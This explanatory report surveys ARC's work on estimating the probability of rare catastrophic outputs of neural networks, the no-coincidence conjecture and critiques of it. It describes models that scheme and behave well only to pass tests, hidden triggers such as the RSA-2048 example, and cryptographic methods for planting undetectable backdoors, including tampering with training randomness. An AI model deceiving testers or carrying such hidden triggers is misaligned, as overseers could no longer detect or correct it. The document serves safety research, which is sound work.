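The context c prevents the advice from just containing the answer. With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, too many to list, so the advice has to describe something more general about the network. G only has to be accurate on average over c, because a particular c might encode an arbitrary program that advice written in advance could not explain.

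ARC believes the principle because it expects whatever G cannot deduce from the advice to be effectively random. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect its output, which otherwise has no pattern. The advice can include the fact that the other 90 bits do not matter. With time for 512 runs, G can then test half of the 1,024 settings of the first ten bits and assume that half of the rest give a 1. If the outputs behave like coin flips, its mean squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for ordinary sampling. With time for 1,024 runs, G can test every setting, so its error is zero.

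The principle is more demanding than the no-coincidence conjecture in several ways. The conjecture requires V to check a circuit for one extreme property, in any polynomial time, while the principle requires G to estimate a number for every network in about the time sampling takes. The conjecture is stricter about advice, because V must withstand misleading advice for 99% of random circuits, whereas G can assume its advice is good. ARC suggests that a version with verifiable advice would need to allow G more time by a factor of the length of θ, which would be impractical for a large network. The principle is also not fully formal, since ARC has no definition of "mechanistic".

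A method that matches sampling can still give useless estimates of tiny probabilities, because an estimator that always outputs zero meets the bound whenever p is well below ε². ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

The principle doesn't specify how to find the advice, so ARC has a second version, called "train and explain". In this version, an explaining algorithm receives the random choices made during training and must produce the advice in about the same time as training took. Training and explaining a model would then take about twice as long as training alone.

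### Products of random factors

The simplest test cases have no parameters θ, and so need no advice. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, an instance is a list of random factors c₁, …, c_k, and the quantity to estimate is the average over x of

F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x).

In the first problem, each cᵢ is a random vector, and F is 1 if cᵢ · x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. For each vector, F is 1 on a halfspace, which contains half of all directions. The average is therefore the proportion of directions in the intersection of k random halfspaces, which is also the probability that all k units in one ReLU layer are active. The typical value is about 2⁻ᵏ, but the exact value depends on the angles between the vectors. For two vectors it is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees, ρ is 0.5 and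 the proportion is 1/3.

ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and approximates the product so far by a polynomial in x. Each multiplication makes the polynomial more complex, so the method then discards all terms above a certain degree. At the end, it outputs the average of the polynomial, which is easy to compute exactly. For the two vectors at 60 degrees, keeping only constants gives 0.25, keeping terms up to degree 1 gives 0.3296, and keeping those up to degree 3 gives 0.3329.

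The permitted degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², so it grows with the budget. In 1,000 dimensions, a budget of a million samples allows degree 2. Low-degree terms are the right ones to keep because of how the remaining factors are distributed. This distribution is known, so ARC can identify which parts of the current product are likely to affect the final average without using the factors' exact values. It does this by computing the eigenfunctions of a matrix-like object that describes the remaining factors, and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues.

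The second problem is random #3-SAT, in which each factor is a random clause of three variables and x is a random assignment. The average is the proportion of assignments that satisfy the formula. The same method starts from (7/8)ᵏ, the estimate that treats the clauses as independent, and corrects it for variables that clauses share. ARC has another algorithm for this problem, based on simulated random walks. It works for some products in which only the signs of certain coefficients are random and an adversary may choose their sizes, so these instances are slightly closer to the worst case than fully random ones.

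ARC says that its methods match or outperform sampling on both problems, up to logarithmic factors in the running time. The arguments are in working notes, not a finished paper. ARC also reports that its algorithm for halfspaces competes with sampling in practice.

The third problem is the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. The input x is a random assignment of workers to jobs, each factor is 1 if a given worker can do the assigned job and 0 otherwise, and the average is the permanent divided by n!. ARC's mechanistic method still does worse than sampling. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda's randomized algorithm efficiently approximates the permanent of every such matrix, so the difficulty is in avoiding random samples.

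If the entries are instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, matching sampling is trivial, as ARC acknowledges. The products for any two different assignments are uncorrelated, so they almost cancel when averaged. For n = 20, the average product has a mean square of 1/20!, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Estimating zero therefore gives a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for a million samples. ARC's 2025 list of solved problems included this one, which shows that matching sampling can sometimes require no understanding of the instance.

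### Wide random networks

The most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The task is to estimate an MLP's average output over normally distributed inputs, given its random weights.

The algorithm, *cumulant propagation*, tracks summary statistics called cumulants for the activity of each layer, without ever running the network on an input. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants describe skewness and three-way dependence. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are 0.

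1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Use the weights to compute the cumulants of each unit's weighted sum. This step is exact if the previous cumulants are.
3. Approximate the effect of the activation function on these cumulants.
4. Repeat for each layer and output the final mean.

This works because each weighted sum in a wide network adds up many small contributions and is therefore close to normal. Higher-order cumulants are small, so the algorithm can ignore those above some order K. The covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n in a network of width n, but the variance of a single unit does not shrink as n grows. The algorithm therefore handles repeated appearances of the same unit separately. Without this correction and a related one, the error does not fall as the network gets wider.

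The main theorem holds for networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials. On average over the random weights, the best version of the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of order n. The proof does not cover ReLU, although Wu et al. expect it can be extended.

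The experiments used ReLU networks, with about 17 billion samples per network as the reference. At width 256 and equal numbers of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about 1,000 times lower error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower error on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K was 4. These comparisons count only the operations that an efficient implementation would need. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

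### Rare outputs of random networks

To turn the average into a rare-output probability, the same experiments replaced the last activation function with a test for whether a unit's weighted sum exceeds 3. They used 205 random networks of width 256, with three ReLU layers before the test, and set K to 3. Cumulant propagation took about as much compute as 5,695 samples, and sampling with the same compute is useless for probabilities much below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, about 100 times smaller. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says more cautiously that the algorithm "sometimes" achieves this.

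Third-order cumulants matter much more for rare events than for common ones. Under a normal distribution, a value exceeds the mean by more than 2 standard deviations with probability 2.3%. With a slight skewness of 0.1, the leading correction raises this to about 2.5%. At 4.6 standard deviations, the same skewness raises the probability from 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, so a method that fits only a mean and a variance would miss more than half of that probability. One baseline in the experiments estimated the mean, variance and skewness from samples. It did better than a normal fit but worse than cumulant propagation, which computes the skewness more accurately.

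The same calculation suggests why the method fails for still rarer events. With a skewness of −0.1, the correction at 4.6 standard deviations would make the estimated probability negative. Further out, the leading correction grows relative to the normal probability, so the neglected higher-order terms also become important. In the experiments, cumulant propagation outperformed the other methods until the probabilities fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than answering zero. This is a real improvement on sampling, but a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹² would still be too rare to estimate at this budget.

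Depth is the other main limit. Wu et al. conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight unless the width also doubled. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when the width stays fixed and the required error tends to zero.

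### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for programming competitions, opened a contest in May 2026 to improve on these methods. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each unit in the final layer. The score depends on the mean squared error and on how much of a fixed computing budget the program uses. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

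In the contest's first main phase, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units and a budget equivalent to about 65,000 network runs. Its final results are still pending. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organizers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

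*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) summarizes entrants' own reports, which give a rough idea of the gap. A participant compiled it with help from a language model, so the figures are unofficial. Many leading entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly around a sphere. One mechanistic entry kept third-order cumulant propagation but added a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs.

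Combining the two approaches can also reduce error. One team used a mechanistic estimate of the activity at layer 9 to correct the final result of its sampling method, which reduced the mean squared error by about 18%. Another entrant reported a computer-checked proof, for an infinitely wide model of these networks, that no fixed set of 66,048 inputs with nonnegative weights can improve on the existing set by more than about 0.02%. If the proof is right, a larger improvement at that size would require using information about the particular network or giving some inputs negative weight.

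The contest is a harder test of how methods handle depth than ARC's paper, but sampling is easier there because the target is an average rather than a rare event. Deep random ReLU networks also give similar outputs for different inputs, so even a few samples come close to the average. Even if sampling does best in the contest, it may therefore not do best at estimating probabilities of 10⁻⁶.

### From random to trained networks

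The first work on trained networks used samples and activations instead of a full analysis of the weights. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a given token would be a small transformer's top choice. They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's token scores. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

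A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero. The best extrapolation method splits each final-layer activation into two components and recombines components from different inputs, which turns n activations into n² artificial ones. It wrongly treats the components as independent and tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that a tester would not have in practice.

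The follow-up's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, moves the copies slightly at random, and repeats. If half survive each stage, 30 stages correspond to a probability of about 10⁻⁹. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied it on a model with two. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could win because it erred toward overestimates. The staged method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so it may count activations that no text would produce.

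Neither method gives the kind of explanation that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants. ARC's *AlgZoo* provides trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters for testing how far away such explanations are. Networks in the best-studied family are trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of random numbers.

| Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate of the accuracy |
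|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest network has two hidden units. In an ideal version, one unit ends up with max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other with max(0, x₀ − x₁), where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers, so the active unit shows which number is smaller. The trained network does almost the same thing, but in part of the input space it weights the two numbers slightly differently, by about one part in 2,048. The line where its answer changes is therefore slightly tilted from x₀ = x₁. The angle between the two lines gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

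For the 432-parameter network, ARC identified several units that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. It used this idea to build a network by hand with 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other units are densely connected, and the small errors in each approximate description add up. Running the network 10,000 times is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, yet ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

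The wide-network algorithm does not solve this problem because it assumes that high-order cumulants are small, and training can make particular ones large. In 2025, ARC planned to supply the important high-order information as advice in a simpler case, a two-layer network with a very wide random first layer and a trained second layer. ARC could then specify the advice but did not yet have an efficient way to use it in general. For deeper networks, ARC hopes to update the advice at every training step, starting from the random network it can already analyse.

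Wu and his co-authors have trained one network, with eight units per hidden layer, to imitate a random network with sixteen, using only mechanistic estimates. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The result shows that the estimates can guide training, but the task was tiny and did not involve rare catastrophic outputs.

All these results are compatible with the hardness theorems, because a theorem about the average error over random weights allows very large errors on networks that random weights almost never produce. For example, someone could replace a few units of a wide random network with a circuit that checks whether the input satisfies a logical formula and changes the output if it does. The circuit would hardly affect the low-order cumulants, so the estimate of p would probably be the same whether or not the formula had a solution.

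Lipton's reduction converts any matrix into a set of random ones, so an algorithm that succeeds on random matrices can be used to succeed on all matrices. Nobody seems to have found a similar way to convert an arbitrary neural network into random ones that still allows a tiny p to be estimated. Without such a reduction, an estimator that works on nearly every random network may still fail on a network built to hide a rare output.

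## What a true or false conjecture would mean for estimating catastrophic risk

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would not provide an estimate of catastrophic risk. The conjecture concerns only whether an explanation exists, and a tester needs more than that to estimate p for a trained network by explaining its behaviour.

| What the tester needs | Best evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
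| An explanation exists | The record of number theory, and triangle counts in random graphs | No proof for circuits, and little evidence from trained networks |
| Someone can find it at a reasonable cost | Mathematicians usually find reasons for the patterns they discover | ARC cannot fully explain a trained network with 432 parameters |
| It covers the rare behaviour, not only the common one | Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶ in random networks | Those networks had no hidden triggers |
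| It gives a usable value of p | The geometry of a 10-parameter trained network predicts its error rate of about 1 in 13,000 | Even a rough multiplicative estimate is NP-hard in the worst case |

An explanation of a network can have high average accuracy and still leave out the behaviour that matters. Suppose a catastrophic trigger occurs with probability 10⁻¹², and an explanation describes everything about the network perfectly except that trigger. Based on this explanation, we would estimate the probability of catastrophe as 0. Including the trigger would correct the estimate, but it would improve the explanation's average accuracy by too little to notice.

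### If the conjecture is true

Even if the verifier V from the conjecture existed, its acceptance of a circuit would not show that the circuit is safe. V must accept every circuit without hits, given suitable advice, but it may also accept structured circuits that do have hits. Rejection with every possible advice string would be more informative, because it would show that the circuit has a hit. But the advice for n = 20 could be about 231,000 bits long, so a tester who tries a few of the 2^231,000 possible strings without success learns almost nothing.

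With an NP oracle, we could find the advice bit by bit, as we would find a satisfying assignment. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could do the same. A reader of *Returning to ARC* therefore said that ARC's hope of finding explanations sounded like a bet on P = NP. The reply was that the hope might well fail but has little to do with whether P = NP.

The reply makes sense because ARC only wants to explain a network while watching the process that creates it, which may be much easier than explaining an arbitrary finished circuit. For example, it may be infeasible to recover the original circuit from an obfuscated one, but anyone who watched the obfuscation already knows the original.

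### Building the explanation during training

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's plan as of 2026. An algorithm monitors training, detects new structure as it enters the weights, and adds it to the advice. A mechanistic estimator uses the advice to estimate p, and the developer trains the network to reduce the estimate. ARC believes monitoring is necessary because the weights of a finished network could, in the worst case, be as unreadable as an obfuscated program.

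*Competing with sampling* gives an example of a fact that only an observer of training would know. Suppose training consists of drawing many random networks and keeping the one with the highest average output. With a million candidates, the chosen network's average would typically be almost five standard deviations above the expected value, purely by luck. No short argument from the finished weights would explain this, but the observer can record that the network is the best of a million, and the estimator can raise its estimate accordingly.

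The estimator must rely on this record without verifying it. ARC accepts this because it wants estimates that are accurate on average over the randomness of training, and because the same people would run both the training and the explaining algorithm. A regulator who receives only a finished network and the developer's explanation has less reason to rely on that explanation.

ARC does not yet know what form the advice should take. One proposal is a compressed description, which is a program that is much shorter than the network and can quickly rebuild it. An estimator would then need to work without advice only on networks that have no such description. ARC hopes a method that works on random networks would also work on those networks.

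The shortest description of a network may be too slow to use. AlphaZero, for example, is a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe it completely, but rebuilding the network from them means repeating the training run. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. It also says that ARC does not fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

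### Matolcsi's objections to the search for explanations

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gives the ambitious version of this plan roughly no chance of success. He reports that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He worries most about how to decide what needs an explanation.

Some facts about a language model have no explanation inside the model. For example, a model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, for reasons that lie in American history. Anyone explaining the model's behavior has to take such facts as given. But if they can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, they will miss a model that behaves well only to pass tests.

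Explaining too much is also a danger. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding a theory that connects them. An algorithm that gets credit for connecting them could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before reaching anything relevant to deception. ARC considered directing the algorithm by tracing a catastrophe detector's alarm back to the parts of the model that could set it off. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no actual plan for doing the tracing.

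He also points out that companies often build new products on an existing base model. ARC cannot watch a training run that has already finished, so it might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

One commenter in the online discussion replied that ordinary training overcomes the same difficulty. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorize and which to derive from a general rule, yet it learns to do this well through gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors). The commenter suggested that a good loss function for explanations might work similarly. Matolcsi objected that training favours simple models that predict well, whereas an explanation must reveal scheming even if doing so makes it neither simpler nor more useful for predicting the model's ordinary performance.

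An ARC researcher conceded that any realistic application would have to deal with facts the model learned from real data. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, has since described a more ambitious goal for ARC, which is to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess-playing network and its opponent. The explanation should predict how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. A single explanation, about as long as the network's weights, should cover all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would deal with the remaining, unstructured detail by computing for longer.

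Under this plan, the algorithm can assume only facts about the input data, and it gives priority to simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the algorithm should not accept it as a fact about the data.

This is a good answer to where to draw the line, but it does not make explanations easier to find. Christiano acknowledges that the new approach is more ambitious and moves the difficulty to earlier stages of the plan. ARC must also still choose which facts about the world to include, and it aims to include roughly those the model has learned. Matolcsi responded that he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage with the update.

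### Would the estimate be usable?

Matolcsi also doubts that an explanation would produce a useful value of p. Suppose ARC discovers that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, p is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, p is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times larger. The correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so it can't be found by analyzing the weights alone.

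ARC usually answered that an estimate needs to be only as good as what the model itself "knows" about its inputs. For instance, a scheming model that waits for a particular signal may have some expectation of how often the signal will appear. Matolcsi says he could never work out what this standard means in general. Extracting one specific belief from a scheming model also seems to him a different problem from estimating a probability over many inputs.

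His example of a hopeless case is estimating how likely ChatGPT is to respond to a prompt of ten random English words with at least 100 words, ending with a threat to kill the user. He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because a reply could drift towards that ending in so many ways.

An inaccurate estimate can still be useful in training. An attacker could search for input distributions on which the estimate is high, and the developer could train the network to lower the estimate on them. Matolcsi finds this approach more promising, especially with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind, but he expects suitable distributions to be very hard to construct. A network trained against a flawed estimate may also learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

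A trigger can also be too rare for this method. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Even if D consisted entirely of random primes of the right length, the probability of drawing a correct factor would be about 10⁻³⁰⁵. Any training signal from such a small probability would be indistinguishable from noise.

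ARC responds that the attacker should be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from. "The prime factors of RSA-2048" describes such a distribution exactly, and p could be 1 on it. Nobody could estimate p by sampling, but a mechanistic estimator might be able to work from the description. Matolcsi knew of no proposal for doing this.

He also called the success of importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments a negative but inconclusive result for the agenda. Experimental results have improved since he wrote, but mainly for random networks.

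### If the conjecture is false

The conjecture could be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. The version for tanh networks already has such a flaw, since its property is not rare. A similar flaw in ARC's version would mean restating the conjecture but would not affect estimates of risk.

The conjecture might fail only for circuits that no training process would produce. The "train and explain" approach could still work in that case, because it is meant to explain only networks that an efficient training process can find. But it would offer no guarantee for weights of unknown origin, such as those an attacker had edited by hand.

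A trained network may be easier to explain than an arbitrary circuit. Anyone with the training program, the data and the random seed can rebuild the network, so its weights are not arbitrary. However, the data may take more space than the weights, in which case this recipe does not compress the network.

The worst possibility for ARC is that training itself produces surprising behaviour with no explanation. An estimator would still output a number, but the number would show only that nobody had found structure that would change it. Treating cubes as random numbers leads to this kind of error, because it predicts solutions of x³ + y³ = z³ that do not exist. In a network, the error could underestimate the risk. Treating the unexplained parts as random might give p = 10⁻³⁰ when some mechanism in them makes it 10⁻⁹. A worst-case guarantee would be impossible, and nobody could tell from the estimates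 which networks they were wrong about.

When the Alignment Research Center published the conjecture, it wrote that a disproof might cause it to "lose faith in our belief that neural networks are explainable" and to "pivot to a new research direction". It made an exception for a disproof that only exposed a mistake in how the conjecture was stated.

Researchers would have trouble telling from experiments whether an explanation does not exist or is merely hard to find. ARC's failure to explain the 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo* is consistent with both. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have solved this case by using the network's weights to compute its accuracy, 0.953019. The code is private, and the result matches a sampled estimate to all six decimal places. Even an estimate from a million samples would have an error of about 0.0002, so the match suggests that the calculation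 may have used the same samples.

### Behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose

Cryptographers have proved that some hidden behaviour is undetectable in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for instance by altering the last digits of the amount. The bank's tests on ordinary applications would show nothing unusual.

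Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can add such a backdoor to any model so that a tester who can only run the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which its output differs from the original's. The result is stronger for some simple training methods, including one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. For these methods, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data.

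Undetectable backdoors would limit how accurately an efficient algorithm can estimate small probabilities. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an ideal training method whose classifiers never change their answer after a small change to the input. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in this method, there are also classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from the clean ones, but for which every input has a small change that reverses the answer. Let p be the probability that a random small change reverses the answer. Then p is 0 for a clean classifier and positive for a backdoored one (assuming inputs with finitely many digits). An efficient estimator of p with a fixed multiplicative error would distinguish the two, so the backdoor would be detectable, contradicting the assumption.

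These backdoors don't contradict the no-coincidence conjecture, because the secret key could serve as advice. But they complicate the plan to watch training. In the stronger result, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor stays hidden even from an observer who sees those numbers, so the observer would have to watch the attacker generate them. An auditor could instead supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together. These remedies work if the outside company provides only computing power, but not if it also designs the training method.

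The theorems are about malicious trainers and do not show that ordinary training ever hides behaviour this well.

Detection may be easier when the defender can examine each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs, then receives a random input to use as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

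If the defender has unlimited computing time, the lowest achievable chance of error is ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions, up to a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the chance of error is of order 0.1%.

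The defender can still succeed with limited computing time for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees of polynomial size and uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes obfuscated programs.

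These positive results require the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose the original function after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell which function was the original. A network that begins to misbehave in 2032 does not have a random trigger, so these results do not directly apply to it.

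### What testers could still do

Testers have other options if explanations do not exist or remain too expensive to find.

| Approach | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | p is probably below 3/n after n runs without a hit | Anything much rarer than 1/n |
| Search for bad inputs | p is positive, with an example to train on | Bad inputs that the search never reaches |
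| Verification of small components | A component never breaks a precisely stated rule | Harm that breaks no stated rule |
| Models built to be explained | p itself, if the model is simple enough | Tasks that such models cannot do well |

Sampling gives the most dependable estimates, but it may not show that the risk is low enough. After a billion runs without a catastrophe, the probability p of a catastrophe on each run could still be about 3 × 10⁻⁹. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would average about three catastrophes a day.

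Search can find much rarer failures. In adversarial training, the standard method, developers find an input that makes the model misbehave and train the model on it. Wu and Hilton present estimation as an alternative because it does not require finding such an input. But search works without an explanation, and importance sampling can turn a successful search into an estimate of p.

Verification is realistic for components far smaller than a language model. A separate program could, for example, block every irreversible action that a person has not confirmed. If someone proves that the program works and that the model cannot bypass it, the probability of an unconfirmed irreversible action is 0, no matter how the model behaves. The model could still persuade the person to confirm a harmful action.

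Decision trees are the clearest example of a model built to be explained, since their expected output is easy to compute when the input features are independent. Christiano and colleagues' runtime defence also works best for decision trees. But so far no model built to be explained seems able to compete with large language models.

Developers can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input, which can destroy a carefully constructed trigger. The defender must know roughly how much the trigger changes an input to choose the right amount of noise. An attacker who knows that amount can design a trigger to survive it. Further training may also fail because some backdoors persist through it.

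### How much depends on the conjecture

The conjecture may well matter little in practice. If it is true, testers still need a way to find explanations, and if it is false, the counterexamples may look nothing like trained networks. The research could also produce useful methods without settling either question. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that ARC will discover a helpful empirical technique even if its larger plan fails.

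Christiano's estimates in *Returning to ARC* also suggest that other things matter more. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Even if those methods could work in principle, he thinks developers may well apply them too poorly to prevent an AI takeover, and a theorem about explanations would do little to fix that.

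He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If we take his "very likely" that explanations exist to mean 90%, and his less than even odds of finding them to mean 45%, the chance of both is about 40%. The remaining factor of four must come from the deadline and from later steps, such as handling real-world data. His doubt about whether explanations exist, which is the question the conjecture addresses, therefore contributes least to his low estimate.

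A failure of the conjecture would matter more if it occurred for networks that training produces, because better search could not then make up for the missing explanations. Christiano's confidence that this will not happen comes mainly from mathematics and physics, where people have eventually understood almost every surprising computation they investigated. But a trained network with trillions of parameters is far larger than any of those computations.

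As of late 2026, ARC is pursuing methods that it can test without settling the conjecture. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training, and that if the whole approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. He would consider an explanation of the *AlgZoo* networks a huge milestone. It would show that some trained networks can be explained even if the conjecture is false for circuits in general, while continued failure would leave the conjecture open.
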